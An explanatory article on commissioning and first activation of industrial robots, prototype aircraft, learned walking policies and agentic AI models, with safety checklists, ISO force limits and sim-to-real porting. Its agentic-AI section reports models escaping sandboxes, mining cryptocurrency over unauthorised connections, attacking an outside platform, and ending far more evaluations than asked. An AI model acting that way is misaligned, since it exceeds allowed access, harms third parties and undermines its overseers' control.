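# Commissioning and First Activation of Robots, Aircraft and Agentic AI Models

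## What counts as the first activation of a new system

Commissioning is the set of planned checks and trial runs that a new system goes through between its construction and its normal use. First activation is the moment during commissioning when the system can first act on something outside itself that matters. For example, ABB's *Product manual* (2022) for the IRB 365, a high-speed industrial picking robot, lists eight checks to carry out around the first motion. Installers clear tools and loose objects from the working area, confirm that every screw holds the robot in position, and remove anything that held it still during service. They check that the workpiece is secure, that all the safety equipment is in place, and that nobody is inside the safeguarded space, which guards or sensors keep people out of while the robot runs. They test any newly repaired part. Finally, they run the application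 in manual reduced-speed mode, with the speed capped and a person holding the enabling device, a three-position hand switch that permits motion only in its middle position.

These checks also apply to machines already in use. ABB prescribes the same eight checks after maintenance or repair. The *Pre-Use Assessment*, a test list from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of lighter arms, applies before first use and again after any modification. Schneider Electric's *Start-Up* instructions call for a new start-up when a configured robot has to work under changed conditions. These makers treat a system as new whenever someone has changed it. This is relevant to AI models, which their developers change continually during training.

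### Commissioning and what it is not

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines commissioning as the process in which staff make all the systems of a new nuclear plant operational and verify that they match the design and meet the required performance criteria. It takes place between construction and the plant's handover to its commercial operator. Robotics uses the word for a similar stage. In its safety standard for robot cells, the international standards body ISO (2025) lists commissioning as a separate stage from design, integration, operation and maintenance. A robotics textbook available through O'Reilly uses the word more narrowly, for an engineer's work in preparing an assembled and calibrated robot for one specific task.

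Component testing comes before commissioning and covers one part at a time, such as a motor on a bench. Certification is a judgement, usually by an outside body, that a product meets a standard, and it can apply to thousands of identical machines. Commissioning concerns one machine in the place where it will work, with the building's power supply and the customer's conveyor. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a site acceptance test in which the installer shows, and the user verifies, that the equipment performs as expected with the site's own utilities and surroundings. Employers should ensure that this test happens before the initial start-up. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires a start-up plan for any new robot, with mechanical, electrical and operational tests both with the power off and with it on. Normal operation begins after these tests,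 once the people around the machine expect it to behave predictably.

### Why the first run is risky in its own way

In a first run, a system's parts operate together for the first time. OSHA notes that design and assembly errors appear during installation and testing, and that a wrong electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic connection may stay hidden until the initial test. Schneider Electric likewise warns that wiring errors, improper mounting and unsuitable parameters can cause unintended motion.

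A system can fail even when each of its parts works. *First Flight Anomalies of First Article Aircraft*, a Flight Test Safety Committee talk by a flight-test veteran, describes a large bomber that lost radio contact on its first flight. The radio had always used the upper antenna during ground tests, so the instrumentation team disconnected it from the lower one and used that position for telemetry, the measurements an aircraft sends to the ground. At take-off, an automatic system switched the radio to the lower antenna position, which works better in the air but was no longer connected to the radio. Staff in the control room could hear the crew through an open microphone on the telemetry link but could not answer until the crew forced the radio back to the upper antenna. Ground tests had not revealed the problem because the switch happened only in flight.

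The devices that should stop a faulty machine are also new. Before first use, Universal Robots has installers test the emergency stop buttons, the safeguard input that halts the arm, and the enabling device. Some of these tests need a moving arm, because installers have to confirm that a button stops the motion and sets the brakes.

Testing also brings people close to machines. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea seized a man and crushed him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* adds that he was checking its sensor before a test run, which sensor trouble had delayed by two days. Police thought human error was a more likely cause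 than a machine fault, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. The death is therefore poor evidence that a sensor failed, but it does show that the man had to check the robot within reach of its arm while its sensing was in doubt.

It is less clear how common such accidents are. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, set-up, testing and repair. These activities include both first runs and later maintenance, and OSHA gives no separate figure for first runs.

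Until a system runs, engineers have only predictions of its behaviour, and they may interpret the first measurements in light of those predictions. The speaker in the Flight Test Safety Committee talk once controlled a cruise missile from the ground on its first test flight. When the missile dropped from its carrier aircraft, debris left over from manufacturing floated up and short-circuited both of its air-data sensors. The flight computer kept using the last reading, Mach 0.4, so it continued accelerating the missile towards a planned Mach 0.7 with control settings meant for the lower speed. Those settings were too strong for the real speed, and the missile began to pitch up and down. A parachute fitted for the test saved it. The speaker had noticed that the missile seemed to gain speed more slowly than it had in the simulator but did not pursue it, although the next display showed the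 true speed from radar.

### Finding the moment

The definition of first activation depends on the words "can" and "matters". "Can" means that first activation happens when the system gains the power to act, whether or not anyone intends to use that power. "Matters" excludes effects such as a lit screen.

The first activation of a robot arm is easy to identify. In Universal Robots' *First Boot* instructions, the installer presses a power button, which starts the control box and lights up the handheld panel, but the arm stays locked. The installer then powers the arm and activates it for the first time by tapping "Unlock", which releases the joint brakes with "sound and slight movements". The load and mounting settings have to be correct before this step, since the company warns that failing to verify them can lead to injury.

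A fast-taxiing aircraft is a harder case. On 20 January 1974 the test pilot Phil Oestricher took the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, down a runway at Edwards Air Force Base for a high-speed taxi test. The first flight was due on 2 February. *What A Wonderful Airplane* (Stout, 1992) reconstructs the run from Oestricher's recollections and report. The plan was to let the main wheels rise a couple of feet for a few seconds. At about 130 knots Oestricher tried the roll control and got no response, presumably because the wheels were holding the aircraft level. Once they left the ground the same control proved far too sensitive, and the aircraft rocked from side to side. Someone had also wired the exhaust nozzle control incorrectly, so the nozzle closed as soon as the weight came off the wheels and roughly doubled the thrust at idle. The tail struck the runway and the aircraft bounced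 and pointed off the edge, at which point Oestricher decided to fly, landing six minutes later.

The test card listed this as a taxi run. Under the definition, the aircraft's first activation had come earlier, when it first moved under its own power, and the roll control was first activated when the wheels left the ground. A complex machine has several first activations, one for each capability it gains, and their timing does not depend on what the test plan calls the event.

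First activation is most clearly defined for a learned policy, a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings, such as joint angles and body tilt, into motor commands many times a second. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Instead of writing its rules, engineers train it by adjusting these numbers, often over a very long series of simulated attempts, until the commands produce the movement they want. In simulation, the network moves no physical hardware. Engineers can also run it on the physical robot with its outputs disconnected and inspect the commands it would have sent. First activation comes when a command first makes the motors apply torque, or turning force.

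A robot may have worked for years under a hand-written controller before a trained network first controls it. The pairing of that network with that robot is new, and every retrained network makes a new pairing. Some engineers train a policy on the physical robot from the start, so first activation comes before the policy has learned anything.

### Why an agentic model has no single first activation

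An agentic model is an AI model that carries out tasks by running code and using tools, files and networks. Its core is a language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. A surrounding program passes the model's output to a computer as commands and returns the results to the model as text, repeating this until the task is done.

Developers teach models to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The current version of the model attempts a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Software then scores the attempt, for instance by how many tests the resulting code passes. An algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's internal numbers, and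 the loop starts again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small example, in which a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers practised on about 280 real software bugs. It worked in a sandbox with no internet connection and earned a reward only if its repair passed the project's tests. Its trainers concluded that they needed to filter its commands, because an agent that can run any command will try dangerous ones.

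The model therefore acts from the first day of this training. Whether that counts as first activation depends on whether the sandbox contains it. If it does, the model's actions affect nothing that matters, much like those of a policy in simulation. Containment sometimes fails. One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about three million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation, and Huang and colleagues report that agents crashed the operating-system kernel beneath them, once through an ordinary file search, and filled storage with runaway output. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a more serious case, in which Alibaba's ROME model opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer during reinforcement learning and diverted the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either action, and the first sign came from security monitoring rather than the training measurements.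 OpenAI describes reinforcement learning runs in May and June 2026 during which a message board emerged among its agents, although the company had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments. For ROME, at least, first activation happened during training, at a time nobody had chosen.

Developers save versions of a model during training, called snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, reports incidents with earlier snapshots that did not recur as severely with the final one. Under the robot makers' rule, each snapshot counts as a modified machine, so testing one does not count as testing the next.

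A model next acts during evaluation, when developers test a snapshot of it on tasks without changing it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model that drove the activity came from the training runs of May and June, and OpenAI had never intended to release it publicly.

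The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer's staff and systems. Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models in coding tools as soon as evaluations during training showed they were ready, but it first held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out, and Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended every similar evaluation running at the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that the evaluations before deployment had missed.

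Customers are the last to get access to a new model, and they don't all get it at the same time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) later released a single model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners.

It is better to follow the YF-16 example and count a first activation each time a model gains access to something new: a leaky sandbox, a test network, the developer's own systems, or a customer's. A single date, set at the first command in the first sandbox, would be simpler but not much use, since most such commands affect nothing outside it. The stages of access overlap. Anthropic, for example, kept adjusting the training of Mythos Preview while staff were using early versions. Reporting practice does not yet account for these stages.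 In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI conceded that no clear standard exists for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears "during training, evaluation, and deployment".

Engineers usually choose when to activate a robot or aircraft for the first time and arrange protection around that moment. They limit speed and force while people are near. They rehearse a learned policy in simulation, then try it on a robot hung from a gantry, a frame with a strap that catches the robot if it falls. If a machine has no safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without harm, they plan in advance how to bring it to a stop. They widen a machine's envelope, the range of speeds, heights or loads in which it has behaved acceptably, in small steps with a review after each. Developers of AI models rely mostly on sandboxes and, more recently,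 on holding a new snapshot back from their own staff. Testing in stages assumes that good behaviour at one stage is some guide to the next, which is not always true. The YF-16's roll control had no effect at 130 knots with the wheels on the ground, but moments later it was throwing the aircraft from side to side.

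## Limiting speed and force while people are near

A fence protects people from a robot only while they stay outside it. During commissioning someone usually has to go inside, because a programmer teaching an arm where to pick up a part needs to see the gripper and part up close. For this work engineers limit how fast the arm can move and give the programmer a switch that stops it. Where people will also share the space with the robot during normal work, engineers limit how hard it can hit them.

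### From power-off checks to automatic mode

An industrial robot cell consists of a robot, its tools, the machines it serves, and the guards and controls around them. The US robot safety standard calls for a written risk assessment before commissioning. OSHA advises a separate assessment for each cell, even when the robots are identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway.

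Before the machine moves, installers make checks that depend on how people will work with it. For the IRB 365 picking robot, they confirm that the safeguarded space is empty. For the CRB 15000, an arm meant for work beside people, ABB has them confirm that nobody is leaning on the robot or has their head or neck close to it. They also check that the arm's padding is secure and that the tool for releasing the brakes is in place. The robot should not move when the power comes on. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

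The safety devices come next. Universal Robots has installers confirm that every safety input and output is correctly connected and works, including devices that several machines share. Its checklist then has seven tests:

- Press the emergency stop buttons and check that the robot stops and its brakes engage.
- Trigger the safeguard input, to which a door switch or light curtain might connect, and check that motion stops. If the cell has a reset, check that the robot stays still until someone uses it.
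- Test the safety boundaries, and check that the robot switches into its reduced mode and back.
- Turn the operating mode switch, if there is one, and check that the icon on the screen changes.
- Use the enabling device to permit motion in manual mode, and check that the robot keeps to reduced speed.
- Check that the robot's emergency stop output brings the entire system to a safe state.
- Check that connected machines detect the robot's signals, such as the one for "robot moving".

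The reset test addresses an accident that OSHA also describes. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the arm struck the worker.

The robot makes its first programmed motion in manual reduced-speed mode. Workers commonly get the direction wrong at this stage. For example, a worker tells the robot to go left and it goes right because it faces another way or hangs from above. At low speed, this mistake is usually recoverable. The programmer then teaches the positions and runs the whole program slowly, watching for collisions. OSHA warns that complex programs contain infrequent movements that can surprise people, so one clean run is not conclusive.

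Finally, everyone leaves and the robot runs in automatic mode with all its safeguards active. OSHA wants employers to check how quickly the robot stops and whether the guards are far enough away for that stopping time. It also suggests recording a checksum, a short code computed from the safety settings, so that employers can tell if someone has altered them.

### The speed cap, the enabling device and the mode selector

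Manual reduced-speed mode, which some makers label T1 or "teach", is limited to 250 mm/s, or about 10 inches per second. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, reproduces part of a table from ISO 10218-2:2025 that lists this limit as mandatory. A particular cell may need a lower limit. OSHA describes the right speed as one slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact, and applies the limit to every part of the installation, not only the tip of the arm.

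The speed cap works together with the enabling device, which has three positions so that the robot stops whether a frightened person lets go or clenches. If the programmer takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels 12.5 cm before the hand responds, while an arm moving at 2 m/s travels a metre. The arm then needs further distance to stop. The device also depends on its holder noticing the danger, so it offers little protection to a colleague the holder cannot see.

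In the table that IBF Solutions reproduces, reduced speed and the enabling function have a default performance level of d, on a reliability scale from a to e, where e is the strictest. The emergency stop needs only level c. A likely reason is that a programmer depends on the speed limit the whole time, but on the emergency stop only after something else has gone wrong.

The mode selector guards against someone switching the robot to automatic while a person is in the cell. ANSI, the US standards institute, explains that under ISO 10218-1:2025, operators should be able to lock the selector in each position, for example with a removable key. A programmer can then take the key into the cell. Manufacturers may use access codes instead of a key. Each selector position permits only one operating mode.

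The standard also covers a manual high-speed mode, which lets a person keep manual control while the robot exceeds 250 mm/s. This is useful for checking a program near its working speed, because some faults appear only then. But the person loses most of the reaction time that made the enabling device effective, so it makes sense to use this mode only after the program has run cleanly at low speed.

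### What the 2025 editions changed

Part 1 of ISO's standard covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished robot cell. Both parts replaced editions from 2011.

In Part 1, ISO (2025) revised the requirements for operating modes, added cybersecurity requirements, and split robots into two classes. According to the switch maker IDEC, Class I robots have lower force and speed, while Class II includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements. ISO also added a test for the maximum force that a Class I arm can exert. For Class II, the draft required safe monitoring of speed in manual reduced-speed mode, as the controls manufacturer KEBA explains in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024). A safety function checks the actual speed, so a fault in the ordinary motion software cannot override the speed limit undetected.

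According to the same interview, the old edition required a safety design that keeps working after a single fault, which usually means two parallel channels. The draft relaxed this by also accepting a rate of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 260 years of continuous running. KEBA's staff wondered whether this would lead to single-channel safety systems.

ISO (2025) shifted the focus of Part 2 from the robot to the "robot application", which includes the workpiece, the program and the surrounding machinery. Both parts now avoid the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless while carrying a large box of paper tissues may be dangerous while carrying a small hot bolt. This matters for commissioning because a cell can be unsafe even if the maker advertises its robot as safe around people.

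Part 2 also now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work within reach of people. The specification's force limits appear in an annex that ISO labels informative, meaning they are guidance rather than requirements.

### How speed becomes force

A robot arm's kinetic energy in a collision is half its effective mass times the square of its speed. Effective mass is the mass the arm behaves as if it has when it hits something. The ISO/TS 15066 estimate is half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) calculate an effective mass of 5.545 kg for the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm, with nothing in its grip.

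At 250 mm/s this arm has 0.17 joules of kinetic energy, as much as the same mass would gain by falling 3 mm. Raising the speed eightfold, to 2 m/s, raises the energy 64-fold, to 11 joules, which is equivalent to a fall of 20 cm.

Energy alone does not determine whether a contact hurts. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. ISO/TS 15066 therefore starts from the force that each part of the body can tolerate and works back to a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The motion has by then lost an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed before impact and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass m_R and the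 body part's effective mass m_H:

μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values. For the face, the permitted force is 65 newtons, the stiffness 75,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass 4.4 kg. With the 5.545 kg arm, the reduced mass is 2.45 kg. The permitted speed for contact with the face is the force divided by the square root of the reduced mass times the stiffness. This is 65 divided by 429, or 0.15 m/s, which is well below the cap of 0.25 m/s (250 mm/s).

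A hand can tolerate more force if it is free to move away. The limit is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 newtons for contact shorter than half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the same two limits to the back of the hand. The limit does not double for brief contact with the face, forehead or skull.

| Contact with the 5.545 kg arm | Permitted force | Mass in the formula | Permitted speed |
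|---|---|---|---|
| Face, free to move | 65 N | 2.45 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.54 kg | 1.39 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, by the specification's formula | 140 N | 0.54 kg | 0.69 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, with the correction of Zanella and colleagues | 140 N | 5.545 kg | 0.22 m/s |

The two rows for a trapped hand show a weakness in the specification. Its formula allows for the hand recoiling and carrying away some of the energy, even when the hand is against a table and cannot recoil. For such cases, Zanella and colleagues replace the reduced mass with the robot's full effective mass, which cuts the permitted speed to less than a third. This correction follows directly from the physics, and installers would do well to use it wherever a fixed object is within the robot's reach.

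Installers can also disagree about which limit applies. A blow to a hand against a table may last only a few hundredths of a second. It counts as sustained contact because the hand is trapped, but also as brief contact because of its duration. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) sets out four readings of the specification for such contacts.

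The force limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study that measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits are fairly cautious. They are less so for sharp tools, because a smaller contact area raises the pressure on the skin. Zanella and colleagues note that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the area.

The 250 mm/s cap cannot make contact with a heavy industrial robot harmless. If an arm with a tonne of moving parts, and so an effective mass of about 500 kg, traps a hand at that speed, the corrected formula gives a force of about 1,500 newtons, eleven times the limit for sustained contact. Real tissue would not behave like an ideal spring under such a load, but the hand would certainly be injured. The cap protects people near heavy robots by giving them time to move or to release the enabling device. Force limits make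 contact tolerable when nobody reacts in time, but they are practical mainly for light arms.

These limits also slow robots considerably. A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to limit its speed as if any contact could be with the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that their example robot arm could move more than ten times faster if it could identify contact with a person's arm or torso and rule out trapping. Another method is to track how close people are. The robot runs fast while nobody is near, slows when someone enters an outer zone, and stops or drops to a tolerable contact speed if they come closer. This recovers much of the lost speed, but people's safety then depends on the sensors that detect them.

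### Who gets hurt, and when

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and confirmed 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the 41 robots were fixed in place. Maintenance came up in 24 of the accounts. Of the 17 that described the maintenance task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

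Layne coded for maintenance but not for commissioning, so these figures don't measure how dangerous first runs are. They are also counts, not rates, because nobody recorded the hours people spent on each kind of work. Maintenance appeared in 8 of the 19 accounts from the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 from the second, but the accounts grew more detailed over those years, which may explain the rise.

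Even the total is uncertain. Layne suspects that the search missed some deaths. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, reports that researchers at the same institute had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. The two searches may have used different definitions of "robot", and Layne found no clear definition of the word.

OSHA's current manual, citing Swedish and Japanese studies, lists assembly and installation among the activities in which many accidents happened. An older OSHA guideline describes studies from the same two countries but mentions neither activity, so the evidence that installation is especially dangerous is weak.

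CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) describes the death of a worker pinned between the back of a robot and a fixed pole. According to the report, the barrier was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry, and none of the workers seemed to have recognised the pole as a hazard. OSHA, describing what appears to be the same case, adds that the robot was running automatically. The speed cap and enabling device apply only in manual mode, so they could not help. Because of the pole, the robot crushed the worker instead of just striking them, and the specification's formula works worst for crushing.

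Nonfatal injuries also suggest that trapping is a hazard. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to OSHA, recommends guards that can detect individual hands and feet, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact.

Layne's figures do not record which mode each robot was in, but the cases Layne recounts from fatality investigations all involved robots that nobody had properly shut down or locked out. This evidence supports the mode selector, and cutting the power where the work allows it, more strongly than it supports any particular speed limit. It cannot show how many people the 250 mm/s cap has saved, because a census of deaths does not count people who dodged a slow robot.

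### Machines that cannot start slowly

Running a robot slowly is safer because its movements produce smaller forces, but this also makes a slow run a poor test of behaviour at full speed. If a robot takes eight times as long to follow the same path, its accelerations fall 64-fold. A slow run will reveal a wrong position or a collision with a fixture, but the forces that make an arm overshoot or throw a part from its gripper will barely appear.

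An industrial arm can move slowly because it is bolted down and its brakes can hold it in almost any position. An aeroplane needs speed to stay in the air. Its lift grows with the square of its airspeed, so at half its flying speed the wings produce only a quarter of the lift at the same angle. Taxiing below flying speed therefore could not show how the YF-16 would handle in the air.

Limits on speed or torque can make a two-legged robot fall. Once the robot starts to lean, gravity makes the lean grow. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, an uncorrected lean nearly triples every 0.3 seconds. The controller has to move a foot into place quickly enough to prevent a fall. Bent knees also need substantial torque just to hold the robot's weight. Some robots can shuffle slowly while keeping their weight over one foot, but this exercises the controller differently from their normal walk.

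ISO 10218-2 does not cover airborne robots or the movement of robots on mobile platforms. Speed limits also work poorly for agentic models. Slowing a model down gives people time to intervene but does not reduce the harm from deleting a file, so developers limit the model's permissions instead. Engineers have to let a walking robot's controller use its full speed and torque from the first step, so they need other means of protection.

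## Moving a learned policy from simulation onto a robot

Engineers usually train a walking robot's policy in simulation. An untrained network outputs more or less random commands, so the robot falls many times, and each fall of a physical robot could damage it or hurt someone nearby. Simulated falls do no damage, and a simulator can run thousands of robots at once. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, from the US robot maker Figure, describes how the company gathers years of simulated practice in a few hours. The company concedes that success in simulation does not guarantee success on a physical robot.

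Sonic, a policy from the chip maker NVIDIA, makes a humanoid robot imitate recorded human movements. Luo, Yuan and colleagues trained it for the Unitree G1 humanoid on 700 hours of motion recordings, using 128 processors for a week (*SONIC*, 2025). In 2026 another team trained a version for the AgiBot X2 Ultra, a humanoid with 31 joints and differently built elbows, wrists and feet. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Claude Opus (an AI model), Chekuri and colleagues, describes the work in unusual detail, including the team's mistakes. They tested the policy in a second simulator, compared its inputs with those used in training, ran a preflight check, and did a dry run with no torque in the joints. Only after these steps, they let the policy move the robot, which hung from a gantry.

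### What differs on the hardware

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap concerns a single policy:

performance gap = |average score in simulation − average score on the robot|

A robust policy can perform almost as well on the robot as in simulation, even if the simulator is inaccurate. On the G1, Sonic completed 124 of 124 motions in simulation and 123 of the same 124 on the robot. But the average position error at the feet was 29.0 mm in simulation and 53.7 mm on the robot, while the upper body's hardly changed. Feet are hard to simulate because real materials deform and slip in ways that simulators simplify. Hands are even harder, and *VIRAL* (2025) describes transfer from simulation as working well for walking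 but finds no equally reliable recipe for handling objects.

Motors are another source of error. Sonic does not set their torque directly. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller turns the target into torque τ:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's actual angle and q̇ its speed. The stiffness k_p determines how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and the damping k_d how strongly it resists movement. Many simulators apply this torque instantly and exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real motors respond late, gears have play, and a drained battery reduces the available torque. Manufacturers' firmware may also filter the commands in ways outsiders cannot inspect.

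Sensor readings can also arrive late. Early on, Menlo's open-source humanoid, Asimov, oscillated violently on startup. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) explains that the robot reads its motors in sequence, so the hip readings are 6 to 9 milliseconds old by the time the ankle readings arrive. Simulators normally supply all the readings at the same instant. Menlo added these delays to its training. It also removed the body's forward speed from the policy's inputs, because the real robot has no sensor that measures it.

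Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026) argues that late messages and missed deadlines cause more trouble than small errors in friction. Menlo now runs the robot's real firmware inside the simulator and delays each motor's reply by a random 0.4 to 2 milliseconds. The claim is an engineering judgement, because Menlo gives no count of failures by cause, but the X2 team also traced most of its problems to software.

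Training can also produce a policy that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary friction, mass, motor strength and other properties from one simulated robot to the next. If the ranges are wide enough, they should include the real robot's properties. The robotics company Figure uses this approach and shows ten of its robots walking with the same unaltered network.

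Menlo varies only what it knows to be uncertain. It found that randomising body mass by 20% made early training unstable, and it argues that preparing for variations that never occur makes a policy too cautious. Instead, the company spent eight months making the robot more predictable, partly through better cooling and cleaner communications. Menlo's *How we achieved zero-shot sim2real for Asimov* (2026) reports that new walking policies work on several units without tuning, though only on flat or mildly uneven ground. This approach is practical for a company that can redesign its own hardware, whereas the X2 team had to work with a controller whose internals it could not change.

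### A second simulator

Simulators calculate contact and friction differently, so a policy that works in only one may depend on that simulator's quirks. The X2 team trained in the Isaac Lab simulator and tested in another, MuJoCo. In the first training run, the policy did acceptably in MuJoCo after about 2,000 rounds of training and then got worse. After 16,000 rounds it failed completely, and the team never put it on the robot.

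The team suspected the physics and kept softening the simulated ground contact in MuJoCo, without success. They found a cause by working in the opposite direction. They changed Isaac Lab to match MuJoCo, one setting at a time, until the policy failed there as well. These are the results for the 16,000-round policy on 15 motions:

| Feature copied into the training simulator | Average share of motion completed | Motions ending in a fall |
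|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Joint friction | 100% | 0% |
| Motor settings | 100% | 0% |
| Foot shape | 49% | 67% |
| All three | 63% | 67% |

AgiBot had supplied three files describing the robot. For training, the team had picked one that modelled each foot as a single solid surface, while their MuJoCo file modelled it as a cluster of small spheres. Nobody had opened the third file, which would have given the training simulator feet matching those in MuJoCo. In the last row of the table, the policy did slightly better with all three changes than with the foot change alone, so the motor settings were partly hiding the fault.

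Claude Opus and colleagues first blamed the feet for nearly all of the failure. They withdrew that explanation after finding a software error that accounted for most of the remaining failure. Their project page, *Sonic AgiBot X2 Port*, still attributes the improvement to the foot correction alone. It shows three saved versions from the first training run collapsing within six seconds and three from the second run finishing the walk. The difference between the runs probably reflects both corrections.

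A second simulator cannot reveal an error that both simulators share. *SONIC-K1* (Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim, 2026) adapted Sonic to a smaller humanoid, the Booster K1. The policy kept the simulated robot upright in 98.7% of tests in the training simulator and 98.4% in MuJoCo, but the real robot, which wore a safety belt, shook its legs during steps and turns.

The team had trained the policy in a simulation where the motors respond without delay and the knee can apply up to 112 newton-metres of torque, although the limit for deployment is 40. When the team added delay in MuJoCo, the policy stayed upright in 98.5% of tests at 20 milliseconds but only 56.0% at 40 milliseconds. With a long delay, the robot's lean has already changed by the time each correction takes effect, so the corrections can make the robot sway. Applying the real torque limits in MuJoCo barely affected the results,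 so delay is the more likely cause.

Kolesnichenko and colleagues then retrained the policy for about nine hours with the torque limits, random delays and two smaller changes. In simulation with the real torque limits and a 40-millisecond delay, the policy tracked 96.6% of motions, up from 76.7%. The real robot walked and turned without the earlier shaking. The team did not test the four changes separately, so the cause of the improvement remains uncertain. They also found that more damping helped in simulation but made the real robot perform worse.

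Simulation tests can more closely match the hardware. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much torque a larger Booster robot's motors deliver at different speeds and put those limits into the simulator before training. They tested the resulting policy in MuJoCo, then in a third simulator through the same software interface that the real robot uses. That last test can reveal an error in how the software is connected, which a comparison of physics alone would miss.

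Even a successful simulation leaves a lot untested. *X2 SONIC*, a separate version for the same AgiBot robot, reports a 19-second walk in MuJoCo without a fall. It warns that the transfer to hardware is incomplete because motor calibration, delay handling, safety supervision and trials on the robot still remain to be done.

### Comparing the policy's inputs

A policy network receives a long list of numbers, and each position stands for a particular quantity. If the robot's software supplies the right numbers in the wrong order, the policy will use them as the wrong quantities. This was the software error in the X2 port.

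The policy received its desired heading as six numbers, taken from the first two columns of a rotation matrix, a three-by-three table that describes an orientation. The training software listed these numbers row by row, but the robot's software listed them column by column. For a heading straight ahead, the two lists would be:

- Training order: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0
- Robot's order: 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

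Both lists contain two ones and four zeros, so they have the same total, largest entry and root mean square. The team's automatic checks compared overall measures like these and passed for months. But if the network reads the robot's list in the training order, the two columns become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which do not describe any orientation. Subtracting one list from the other, position by position, would have exposed the error immediately.

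Standing still did not reveal the error either, because standing does not depend on the heading. Within half a second of starting to walk, the simulated robot was facing 179.9° away from its intended heading. A one-line code fix, with no retraining, reduced the largest heading error to 8.8° and let the same network walk for 12.24 seconds in MuJoCo instead of 2.22. Across a wider set of motions and starting directions, the average time before a fall rose from 2.43 to 5.48 seconds. A new policy trained with the correct feet reached the test's 30-second limit every time.

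The team found another ordering error, in a small adapter between the exported network and the program that assembled its inputs. In separate tests, the exported network had matched the original and the program had matched the training simulator, but the adapter rearranged the inputs in the wrong direction. The team caught the error by comparing the final joint commands with the original network's. They differed by about three radians, or roughly half a turn. After the team removed the adapter, the difference fell below two millionths of a radian.

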